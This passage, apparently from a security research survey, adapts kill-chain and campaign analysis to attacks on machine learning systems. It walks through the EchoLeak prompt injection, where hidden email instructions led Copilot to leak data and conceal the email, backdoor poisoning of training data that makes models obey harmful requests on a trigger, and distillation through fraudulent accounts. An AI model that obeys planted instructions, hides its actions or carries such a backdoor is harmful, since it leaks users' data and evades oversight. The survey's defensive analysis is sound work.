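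A more basic weakness of the comparison with malware is that a working program normally does the same thing each time it runs under the same conditions, but a model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. McHugh therefore recommends recording how often an attack works instead of whether it works. The table of 36 cases does not distinguish a phase that succeeds in 5% of attempts from one that succeeds in 95%.

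McHugh also warns against forcing attacks into a sequence, since the phases are optional and need not occur in order. McHugh's scheme describes the parts of a prompt injection, such as the harmless text that carries it and the route by which results reach the attacker. It is useful for comparing attacks, but it describes what the attacker sent more fully than what happened afterwards. Damianakis and Psounis likewise classify how attackers construct their text and deliberately leave out delivery and goals, so neither their scheme nor McHugh's replaces a kill chain.

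### Newer proposals

At least three more chains for AI agents have appeared since the promptware paper. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers personal agents that act on a user's own computer. *ChainWatch* (2026) covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools. *Agents of Chaos* (November 2026) covers attacks on agents in general.

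| Proposal | Phases in order |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw analysis | Initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation, impact |
| *ChainWatch* | Reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Insertion, exposure and selection, interpretation and planning, activation and action, persistence and propagation, detection and recovery |

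The OpenClaw chain takes five of its phases from ATT&CK's tactics and adds context manipulation, in which the attacker corrupts the material the model is reasoning about. The model then produces what the attacker wants even though no malicious code has run. Because the other phases are conventional, an analyst can follow an attack out of the model and into the computer, a part of the attack that the promptware chain does not cover. The OpenClaw chain has no phase for persistence, although according to the same analysis attackers can leave lasting backdoors.

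*ChainWatch* adds two phases to the promptware chain before the injection. The attacker first finds out which tools are available, then behaves normally for a while so that monitoring software comes to classify the activity as harmless. This puts reconnaissance back at the start, where Hutchins and colleagues had it. An attacker can study a system from outside before the injection and again from inside after it, so the two positions are compatible, but an analyst who reads "reconnaissance" in a report needs to know which chain its author used.

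*ChainWatch* also lists signs that defenders could observe in each phase. During escalation, for example, an agent that had only been reading data begins to change it. During exfiltration, it reads data and then sends something over the network. Ordinary work can produce the same signs, such as when an assistant reads a file and emails a summary of it. The last phase covers only data theft, so an attack that deletes files or makes a payment has no obvious place in the chain.

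*Agents of Chaos* pays more attention to time. In the insertion phase, the attacker plants malicious content in a web page, a tool's description, a stored memory or a piece of software. An agent may not encounter it until much later, and may then have to select it from other material before acting on it. The attack can therefore begin in one component and take effect in another after the attacker has stopped acting. The sixth phase, detection and recovery, is the defender's work, so the chain has five phases in the sense that Hutchins and colleagues used the word.

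## What a model of a single machine learning attack needs

Most of these proposals borrow phase names from the 2011 kill chain or from ATT&CK. It is more useful to keep the features that made the original chain work: a clear unit to count, phases that depend on earlier ones, and evidence and countermeasures for each phase. Some of these features need restating for machine learning attacks, because models respond to inputs statistically and many attackers never enter the owner's network.

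### What counts as one attack

A malicious email is easy to count as one attack, but if somebody sends a classifier 5,000 slightly different images to find one that it misreads, that could be one attack or 5,000. Counting each query separately would record thousands of failures and hide that the attacker was learning from them. If the count instead grouped everything the attacker ever sends, it would describe a campaign rather than a single attack.

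Analysts can treat everything an adversary does to cause one harm through one target system as a single attack. Under this rule, most of the 5,000 queries are preparation, and the analyst records how many there were. Analysts have to guess the attacker's intent to apply the rule, so they may have to split or merge attacks later. Poisoned web pages are harder to count because several developers may train on them. Each developer's model is a separate target, so the resulting attacks share their first phases.

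### Dependence, and attacks with few phases

An arrow from one phase to the next should mean that the second could not have happened without the first. Dates should be recorded separately, because they are a poor guide to the order of phases. An attacker may publish a poisoned document months before a developer trains on it, and the effect may appear a year after that. But the effect can't appear unless the model has learned from the document, and the model can't learn from a document that the developer has filtered out. The argument that blocking one phase breaks the chain relies only on this dependence.

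The chain also has to allow for short attacks. Nassi and colleagues accept that attackers may skip phases, merge them or run them at the same time, and three of their 36 cases have only two phases. *Odyssey*, a MITRE report on machine learning security (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), gives an even simpler example. When the blogging site Tumblr began to use machine learning to flag adult posts in 2018, some users got round it by adding innocuous, unrelated content to their posts.

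An analyst who expected seven phases might look for steps that these users never took. When a phase is blank in the record, the analyst should therefore say whether the attack didn't need it, the defenders stopped the attack before that phase, or there is no evidence. The analyst has reason to keep looking only in the third case.

### Success rates and harm

A model may follow an instruction it has refused before, so the number of tries matters. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A claim that an attack or a filter "works" therefore means little without a success rate and a number of tries. The rate also needs a unit, such as per query, per conversation or per trained model.

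Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is a poor measure of harm. Winder and colleagues separate the consequences for the model from those for the larger system. They describe "sponge" attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that take the model far more time or energy than usual to process. The model could still answer every input correctly while other users wait. Analysts should define harm by what the owner uses the system for. A few extra errors might not matter in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but they matter a great deal in a malware detector if an attacker chose the files it misclassifies.

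### Evidence that somebody else may hold

For each phase, the chain should list what evidence an attack leaves behind, who has that evidence and what a defender could do. Who has the evidence mattered less in 2011, when Hutchins and colleagues could expect most of it to be on the victim's own network and computers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a counterexample, a demonstration called ShadowLeak. Hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from the service's own computers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might have recorded nothing. An investigator who followed the original chain's advice to check outgoing traffic could have searched the wrong logs.

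### An evasion attack on a malware detector

The security product Cylance used a machine learning model to recognise malware. According to Winder and colleagues, researchers exploited this model by adding strings of text to malicious files. The malware behaved as before, but Cylance no longer detected it.

This attack fits a chain well. The attacker studies the detector, prepares the file and gets it scanned. The detector then misjudges the file, and the malware can run. The detector's log is poor evidence because it records the file as harmless. A second tool that watches what programs do after they start could still stop the attack at the last phase. A defender also needs to know whether the extra text disguises one piece of malware or most malware, because the second problem would be much more urgent.

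The detector's overall accuracy would hardly change if it missed one malicious file. The harm comes from what the malware does next, so for an intruder, evading the detector is only one step in an ordinary kill chain.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker who poisons training data may have to wait much longer for a result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

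Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which are words or parts of words. The aim was to create a backdoor. The backdoor was a hidden habit, learned in training, of writing normally until the trigger appeared and then producing gibberish. The researchers scored how improbable the model's text was with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the score by more than 50.

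The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with increases above 200. This held even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

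The phases show how much of an attack this result covers:

| Phase | What has to happen | What Souly and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The attacker writes the documents | Yes |
| Placement | The documents get into the training data | No, the researchers put them there |
| Training | The model learns the trigger | Yes |
| Survival | The backdoor outlasts later safety training | No |
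| Triggering | Somebody enters the phrase | Yes, in tests by the researchers |
| Harm | The output damages something the owner cares about | No |

Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack from end to end. For the placement phase, they cite Carlini and others, who argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That makes placement plausible, but the developer might still filter the documents out. The 250-document result is therefore strong evidence about the training phase but provides little evidence about how likely a real attack is to succeed.

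A model of this kind of attack needs more than one success rate. In a further experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The researchers recorded how often the model switched after the trigger, how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a similar phrase. An attacker wants all three figures to be high, because somebody would notice a backdoor that activated at random. The first figure fell slowly when the researchers continued training on clean data, so a rate measured straight after poisoning may overstate how often the trigger works by the time anyone uses the model.

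The poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. The harm depends on the behaviour the attacker chooses. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. A hidden way to bypass a chatbot's refusals defeats the purpose of its safety training, which is more serious than the nuisance of gibberish.

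Defenders have one advantage because the attacker has to settle on the documents before the defender acts. The developer can inspect the data before training, look for backdoors in the finished model or train it further on clean data, but a user who encounters the trigger a year later can do none of these.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

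1. The attacker writes the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter doesn't recognise them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. It normally removed outside links, but it missed ones written in a less common format.
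4. The address belongs to an image, which the employee's program tries to load automatically.
5. The program blocks images from unapproved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list. That service contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that still required the user to click a link. EchoLeak needed no click, so the employee had no chance to stop the attack.

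Each step depends on the previous one, but the attacker doesn't control when or whether the second happens. According to McHugh, the researchers repeated the instructions under many different headings in one long email, so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it whatever the employee asked about. The success rate therefore depends partly on the questions employees ask, and a test with a single convenient question would overstate it.

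Reddy and Gujral also include a table of eight defences against six malicious steps, similar to the course-of-action matrix by Hutchins and colleagues. They expect strict limits on image sources to stop the automatic leak. They expect separating outside text from trusted instructions to help at earlier steps but fail at the final leak. The table is useful for planning, but its entries are predictions. Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" in one sentence, but state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments.

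Copilot could have answered the employee's question correctly while leaking the data, so measuring accuracy would again not have revealed the harm. Even experts who rate harm on the same scale can disagree. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attack on a customer.

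### The Binance theft and ordinary intrusions

A chain for machine learning attacks also has to connect with the ordinary kill chain. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of their steps used the company's own AI tool. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises Binance's account:

- **June:** Engineer A clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned what A and A's colleagues did.
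- **September:** A false recruiter interviewed Engineer B and set an "assignment". Its hidden code infected B's work computer and connected it to a C2 server.
- **20 October:** The attackers used B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of A and Engineer C. On A's computer they found a token, a digital pass that allowed its holder to deploy software.
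- **29 October:** They logged in to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy their own software and started the theft. Binance's wallets sent out the money within about four minutes.

Binance dealt with the June infection, and the attackers kept only information about the team from it. Engineer A had been trying to install an AI programming tool, but any popular program could have served as the bait. Landymore (2026) blames the June download because of that tool, so the article's headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes too far.

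The internal AI tool matters more here. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, calls it the only new part of the attack. Every other step, from the fake recruiter to the reused credentials, used a familiar method that needed no AI.

If the network intrusion and the use of the AI tool were recorded separately, both records would be hard to understand. The record for the AI tool would begin with a request from a real employee's computer, which might look normal. The network record would show the attackers on B's computer and then, without explanation, on two others. An analyst needs one arrow from B's infected computer to the AI tool and another from the tool to the other two. The promptware chain already allows for the second kind of arrow, but the Binance case shows that an ordinary intrusion can also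 supply the access for the AI step.

The published accounts don't explain what the attackers did with the tool. They may have tricked its model or used permissions that the tool already had. In the second case, they didn't attack the model itself, and training it to resist prompt injection would not have helped. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. An analyst should be able to record the AI step as unexplained and still see that the theft, as it happened, depended on it.

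### Whether one chain can cover all of them

A sceptic could reply that these attacks have too little in common for one chain. A very general outline does fit all three of the test cases:

| Phase | Malware detector | Training data | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Study the detector and alter the file | Write documents containing a trigger | Word the email to pass the filter |
| Place | Get the file scanned | Get the documents into the training data | Send the email |
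| Process | The detector scans the file | The developer trains the model | Copilot retrieves the email |
| Affect | The detector calls malware harmless | The model responds to the trigger | Copilot puts data in an image address |
| Harm | The malware runs | Users get useless or dangerous answers | The attacker receives the data |

But the outline fits partly because it is vague. "Process" covers both a quick scan and a training run that may take months, and no defence would work on both. A catalogue of techniques gives defenders more detail. Damianakis and Psounis could match many entries from the first two promptware phases to specific techniques, such as role-playing or disguising words as pictures. Their catalogue covers only how attackers construct their text, so it would describe the wording of the EchoLeak email better than how the data left the company.

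Attack graphs are a stronger alternative, because they can show several routes and parallel steps. *AttacKG* (2021) analyses reports of ordinary intrusions, building a graph of each attack and comparing it with graphs of known techniques. It argues that this works better than matching isolated pairs of actions and objects, because different techniques often share some actions. The Diamond Model's activity threads are also graphs, and they could represent the Binance theft without new phases.

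One detailed chain won't fit every attack, as the sceptic says, but if every attack has its own graph, analysts will struggle to compare a hundred of them or to notice that most of their defences address the same phase. A sensible compromise is to draw a graph of each attack, label its steps with a few broad phases, and use a catalogue for the details. Order is useful even within a single prompt injection. McHugh records the attacker's goals as an ordered list because later goals may depend on earlier ones.

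### Testing a proposed model

A phase model is of little use if two analysts divide the same attack differently. This happens easily, as it did with EchoLeak. McHugh means something different by its privilege escalation than Nassi and colleagues do, and Damianakis and Psounis treat that step, in which Copilot mixed the email with internal documents, as a delivery channel.

Researchers could measure such disagreement by giving the same cases to several coders who work independently. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

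κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when a phase is very common. Suppose two coders each find privilege escalation missing from three of 36 attacks, but only one attack is on both lists. They agree on 32 of the 36 attacks, or 89%, yet kappa is only 0.27, because two people who both answer "yes" nearly every time will usually agree by chance.

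Coders should agree on a chain with a handful of phases at least as well as they do on ATT&CK, which has hundreds of techniques. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), coders labelled sentences from 83 incident reports and reached an average kappa of 0.68, but only 57% of the techniques met the study's standard of 0.7. The coders for *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached 0.76 before discussing their differences.

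These averages can hide a more basic disagreement about what happened. In one *CTI-HAL* (2025) example, one coder marked 22 passages in a report about APT29 and the other marked 19. They had 11 passages in common and gave 8 of them the same label. The agreement score for this report was 0.67, but the coders fully agreed on only 8 of the 30 passages that at least one of them had marked. *AnnoCTR* (2024) compared the full sets of techniques that two people found in each document and reported an average overlap score of only 54%. Coders of machine learning attacks should likewise have to identify the steps themselves, not just label a prepared list.

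Discussion between coders can also make a scheme look more reliable than it is. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored how well language models understood malicious web requests. Their kappas were initially between 0.22 and 0.41, but rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 after they compared notes and adjusted their scoring. When a fourth expert checked the scores on a second set of cases, agreement was only 0.59 on a related measure. The fairest test of a phase model would use new coders, written instructions and attacks that the model's designers had not chosen.

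Coders can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of the main risks to language model applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with so much uncertainty that the true agreement might be no better than chance. Incident records have gaps, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it shows why a second kind of test is necessary.

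Researchers could test a phase model by experiment. Blocking a phase that the attack requires under the model should stop the attack, while blocking an optional one should not. Reddy and Gujral plan to release an imitation of Copilot for research. With such a system, researchers could repeat an attack like EchoLeak many times, turn on one defence at a time and compare the success rates with the chain's predictions.

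## What campaign analysis of machine learning attacks needs

An experiment on an imitation of Copilot could show which steps an attack like EchoLeak depends on, but not who would send such an email to a real company or what they would want. Suppose a researcher, a thief and a business rival each hide the same instructions in a web page, and each time an AI assistant follows the instructions and sends out a confidential file. The three attacks have the same phases, and the same defences would stop them. To tell the attackers apart, an analyst has to know who else each one targeted, what they did when a defence stopped them, and where the file went.

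To answer those questions, analysts must link attacks to one another. They need records of what real adversaries have done, indicators that recur across attacks, evidence from more than one victim, and categories of goals that different people would apply the same way.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

None of the 36 promptware cases is clearly a record of an attack by an uninvited adversary, although Nassi and colleagues describe them as a mixture of studies and real-world incidents. Judging by the authors and titles in the paper's references, 35 are demonstrations or tests by researchers, security companies and, in one case, a newspaper. The remaining case is Freysa, a public game in November 2024.

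Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a pot of money, and players paid to send it messages trying to persuade it to hand the money over. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages and that a message cost $444.36 by the end. The winner took about $47,000. The money was real, but the organisers had invited the attempts, so the case is weak evidence of how thieves behave.

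The paper mentions real thefts only in passing. A note on the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT's search tool refers to a documented cryptocurrency theft. Elsewhere, Nassi and colleagues cite the loss of about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, from a cryptocurrency agent called AIXBT. According to one news report in their references, somebody scammed the agent into sending the money. According to another, a hacker got into its control dashboard, in which case the attack may not have involved a prompt.

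Demonstrations can't reveal an adversary's campaign, however many analysts collect. If analysts linked these 36 cases by the usual rules, the clearest campaign would be Rehberger's. It lasted from June 2023 to December 2025, covered 12 attacks on products from Bing Chat to GitHub Copilot, and reused methods, such as planting lasting instructions in the memories of both ChatGPT and the programming assistant Windsurf. The links would be correct, but they would show only one researcher's interests.

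The evidence that analysts use to infer goals is also missing or misleading. Researchers tend to choose a target because nobody has broken it in that way before. They usually steal test data from themselves, so analysts can't trace it to a buyer. The timing reflects publication, so two of the cases date from December 2025, when Rehberger presented them at a hacker conference. Once the maker has fixed the flaw, a researcher, unlike a persistent adversary, has little reason to come back and try to get around the fix.

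### Indicators that recur

Demonstrations show what traces an attack can leave. An attacker who never enters the owner's network may leave no installer or backdoor for analysts to compare, but still needs a way to reach the model and, in a theft, somewhere to send the results.

| Indicator | Why it might recur | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Attackers may keep using it until the provider bans it | A reseller may share it among many customers |
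| Payment method | A working card is harder to get than an email address | The card may belong to another victim |
| Hosting and IP addresses | Attackers reuse servers that work | Unrelated attackers may use the same relay service |
| Prompt text | Automated systems often send the same wording every time | People copy published prompts |
| Destination of stolen data | The attacker has to collect the data somewhere | It may be a popular service or a newly bought domain |

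Prompt text is the closest equivalent to the encryption method that Lockheed Martin's analysts recognised in 2009, but an attacker can easily vary it by asking a language model to rewrite it. The destination for stolen data can also be cheap to replace. In the ForcedLeak demonstration against a Salesforce agent, researchers showed that an attacker could send customer data to an expired web domain that cost $5 and that the software still trusted. These indicators are therefore most useful in combination, particularly when an attacker would have to change several of them separately.

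### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Better records of real adversaries come from model extraction. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers often use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were covertly distilling their models, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

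Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is consistent with the total. MiniMax was responsible for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, so the total is a poor guide to what DeepSeek did. The number of accounts is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't divide it by company or say whether it includes a single network of more than 20,000 accounts mentioned in the paper.

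The accusations grew during the year. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter to two American senators in June, in which Anthropic said that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic (2026) reported on seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
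|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't a fair way to rank the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day in the period reported.

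The two sets of figures for Alibaba are compatible if its activity increased sharply, from 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the letter to an average of about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have discovered older traffic after writing the letter. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. In September Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size.

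Outsiders can check this arithmetic but not the logs behind it. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI provided some support in September 2026, when they published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They name six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's September report. This agreement is less reassuring if the agencies relied on the AI companies for details that only those companies could observe. The advisory also contains at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

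None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by the time TechInformed reported the story. China's Ministry of Commerce replied later, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which came out in July. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second point doesn't address the accusation of using false accounts, and the ministry spoke for the government, not the companies.

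### Testing the links

Under the counting rule for single attacks, everything MiniMax did to copy one Claude model is one attack, not 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax began a second attack by redirecting nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A campaign consists of one company's attacks on different models and providers over time.

Cloppert advised looking for indicators that are distinctive, hard to change and spread over several phases. A single prompt is rarely distinctive. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might do. Tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much more distinctive. The most distinctive evidence is the metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. Anthropic says that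 it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through metadata, and that the metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Accounts are easy to change because the networks that supply them replace each one as soon as Anthropic bans it. Alibaba moved to its second pool of accounts soon after losing the first. Anthropic still attributed the new traffic to Alibaba, so it must have recognised something other than the accounts, possibly a fixed prompt that Alibaba added to every request. The prompt told Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering.

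The evidence also covers several phases. In DeepSeek's case it includes shared payment methods, synchronised timing and the content of the prompts. In MiniMax's case Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare its timing with MiniMax's public plans. But some of these matches may not be independent, because IP addresses, payments and timing could all come from one reseller, much as the backdoor and its server address came from one source in 2009.

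Resellers are the biggest risk to the links between attacks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so companies there buy access through proxy services, which open accounts in false names and pass requests along. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an analyst who grouped attacks by account would have combined three companies into one adversary. An analyst could also split one company into several adversaries. SenseTime, for example, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which came from accounts that SenseTime may never have used.

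The evidence Anthropic describes is strong enough to show coordination. The attribution to particular companies is plausible but depends on metadata that Anthropic hasn't published. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

### Recording what the adversary wants

"Model extraction" describes the result of an attack, which may differ from its purpose. Moonshot used Claude both to collect training data and to serve customers, sending some of their questions to Claude and passing off the answers as those of its Kimi model. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days in June to clean up material it had already harvested. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems on which it develops models.

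A record that contains only the word "extraction" would hide these differences. A workable set of goals might be:

- copying a model's abilities
- using or reselling a model without permission
- stealing data
- stealing money
- changing what a model tells other people
- gaining access to another system
- testing or research, with or without the owner's consent

Analysts should be able to choose more than one goal, give each a confidence level and enter "unknown", as MITRE does for C0017. The last category would also keep a demonstration or an invited game from being counted as a theft.

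### What the provider, the company and the user can see

The evidence for a campaign is usually divided among the provider that runs the model, the company that builds it into a product and the person who uses the product.

| | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, payments and connection details from all its customers | Other providers' traffic, the client behind a reseller, or what happens to the answers |
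| Deploying company | Its own documents, the tools its agents used and its outgoing traffic | Similar attacks on other companies |
| User | The question, the answer and perhaps a strange link | What else the model read, or even which model answered |

The provider has the best chance of linking attacks. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so on its own it could have passed for an ordinary user's. Moonshot's customers had no way of noticing, because they thought they were using Kimi.

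For prompt injection, the deploying company often has better evidence than the model provider. It may still have the email or document that contained the injected instructions, and it knows whether any stolen file mattered. The provider might notice the same hidden text in requests from several customers, but only if it keeps and searches the contents of those requests. If a company runs an openly available model on its own computers, no provider sees the requests.

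Attackers can also divide their work among providers. Zhipu built a set of hacking challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. From its own logs, each provider would see only somebody practising computer security or somebody marking exercises. Zhipu had first tried a newer Claude model but switched because that model's safeguards were stronger, so effective safeguards at one provider can push misuse to another.

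### How organisations share incidents

Public collections of AI incidents are mostly designed to record harm, not to link attackers. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), records the Freysa game as an incident because an AI system's failure led to an unauthorised transfer of real funds. The entry leaves out that the transfer was the point of the game. Its AI-written summary describes the winning text only as "a strategic message", which may be useful for counting kinds of harm but doesn't let an analyst compare the attack with another. The case studies in MITRE's ATLAS are more useful for comparing attacks because they describe techniques, though a shared technique is weak evidence of a shared attacker.

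AI companies exchange more specific evidence in private. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, though in the September report it adds "where appropriate". It occasionally publishes indicators too. For a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to defraud people, it listed an IP address, a server name and the apps' internal names, and it warned other AI companies whose models the network had used for other parts of the work. Its accounts of distillation include company names and totals but no such indicators, so another provider can't use them to search its own records.

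NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that offer many models through one interface. Aggregators matter here because they automatically hide information about the user from the provider. The agencies' advisory names companies, models and copied abilities, which helps show what the adversaries want but is less useful for recognising their next account.

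### A precedent from Meta

Hutchins, who co-wrote the 2011 kill chain paper, later applied the idea to whole operations in another field. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) presents a ten-phase model based on the work of Meta's investigators, who deal with spies, scammers, propagandists and organised harassment. Each of these fields had its own models and vocabulary, but some adversaries worked in several at once. The Ghostwriter operation, for example, combined hacking with disinformation.

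Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance. This one begins earlier, because somebody who wants to study targets on social media generally needs an internet connection, an email address and a disguised account first. Many of the phases have an equivalent in the extraction of Claude:

| Phase | Example from Nimmo and Hutchins | Possible equivalent in model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Setting up email addresses | Opening accounts with stolen cards |
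| Disguising assets | Using computer-generated profile pictures | Connecting through home internet addresses |
| Gathering information | Searching for targets on social media | Finding out which models have weaker safeguards |
| Coordinating and planning | Publishing lists of targets | Synchronising requests across accounts |
| Testing platform defences | Posting variations of a forbidden image | Trying 12,000 ways to extract a model's reasoning |
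| Evading detection | Misspelling key words | Mixing in other customers' requests |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Posting without seeking an audience | None |
| Targeted engagement | Emailing chosen victims | Aiming prompts at one ability, at a stretch |
| Compromising assets | Taking over accounts | Collecting the model's reasoning |
| Enabling longevity | Replacing banned accounts | Moving to a second pool of accounts |

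The two engagement phases fit badly because Nimmo and Hutchins designed the model mainly for operations in which people target other people. The phases for acquiring and disguising accounts fit much better, and the promptware chain lacks them.

Analysts can use the model to find the earliest point at which they could have detected an operation, to compare several operations, or to share findings with other teams. In a hypothetical example, investigators find an influence operation that uses an obscure email provider and computer-generated profile pictures. They find in their records that spies and spammers use the same kind of pictures but not the same email provider, so detecting the pictures is more useful. Providers of machine learning models could likewise look for methods of opening accounts that fraudsters and distillers share.

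Nimmo and Hutchins leave out strategic goals because investigators can't observe them directly. This makes the records more reliable, but the model then covers how an adversary works and not why. A version for machine learning would need a separate field for goals, clearly marked as inference.

They also suggest treating a persistent adversary's operation as new if most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets have changed, though they admit the distinction is largely arbitrary. When people connected with Russia's Internet Research Agency began working from Ghana in 2020, they had new premises, new accounts and a false identity as a local charity, so this counted as a new operation. The rule would work poorly for model extraction, because a company that changed resellers could replace all its accounts and disguises overnight while sending the same prompts for the same purpose.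 Analysts deciding whether an extraction operation is new should give more weight to the prompt text, the abilities the attacker wants to copy and how the answers are used.

Three case studies show that investigators can fill in the phases, but not that doing so helps them catch more operations. The fullest, on how Russian military intelligence stole and published American political emails in 2016, relies on a US indictment for details such as server rentals and payments. Investigators rarely have that much evidence, and nobody has published anything comparable about an extraction campaign.

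### Privacy and commercial secrets

Providers have good reasons not to publish all their evidence. The requests that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent to Claude included the names, email addresses and company data of people who had no part in the extraction. One user had loaded surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu, and another had exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic had to examine this material to understand the campaigns, but publishing it as proof would have harmed the same people again.

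Nimmo and Hutchins suggest sharing less detail as the audience grows. Companies might exchange IP addresses with each other but tell the public only about patterns of behaviour. Much of the useful evidence about extraction can be separated from users' conversations. For instance, Alibaba's prompt was the same in every request, so Anthropic could give it to other providers without the text around it. Payment details are more sensitive because a stolen card identifies its real owner.

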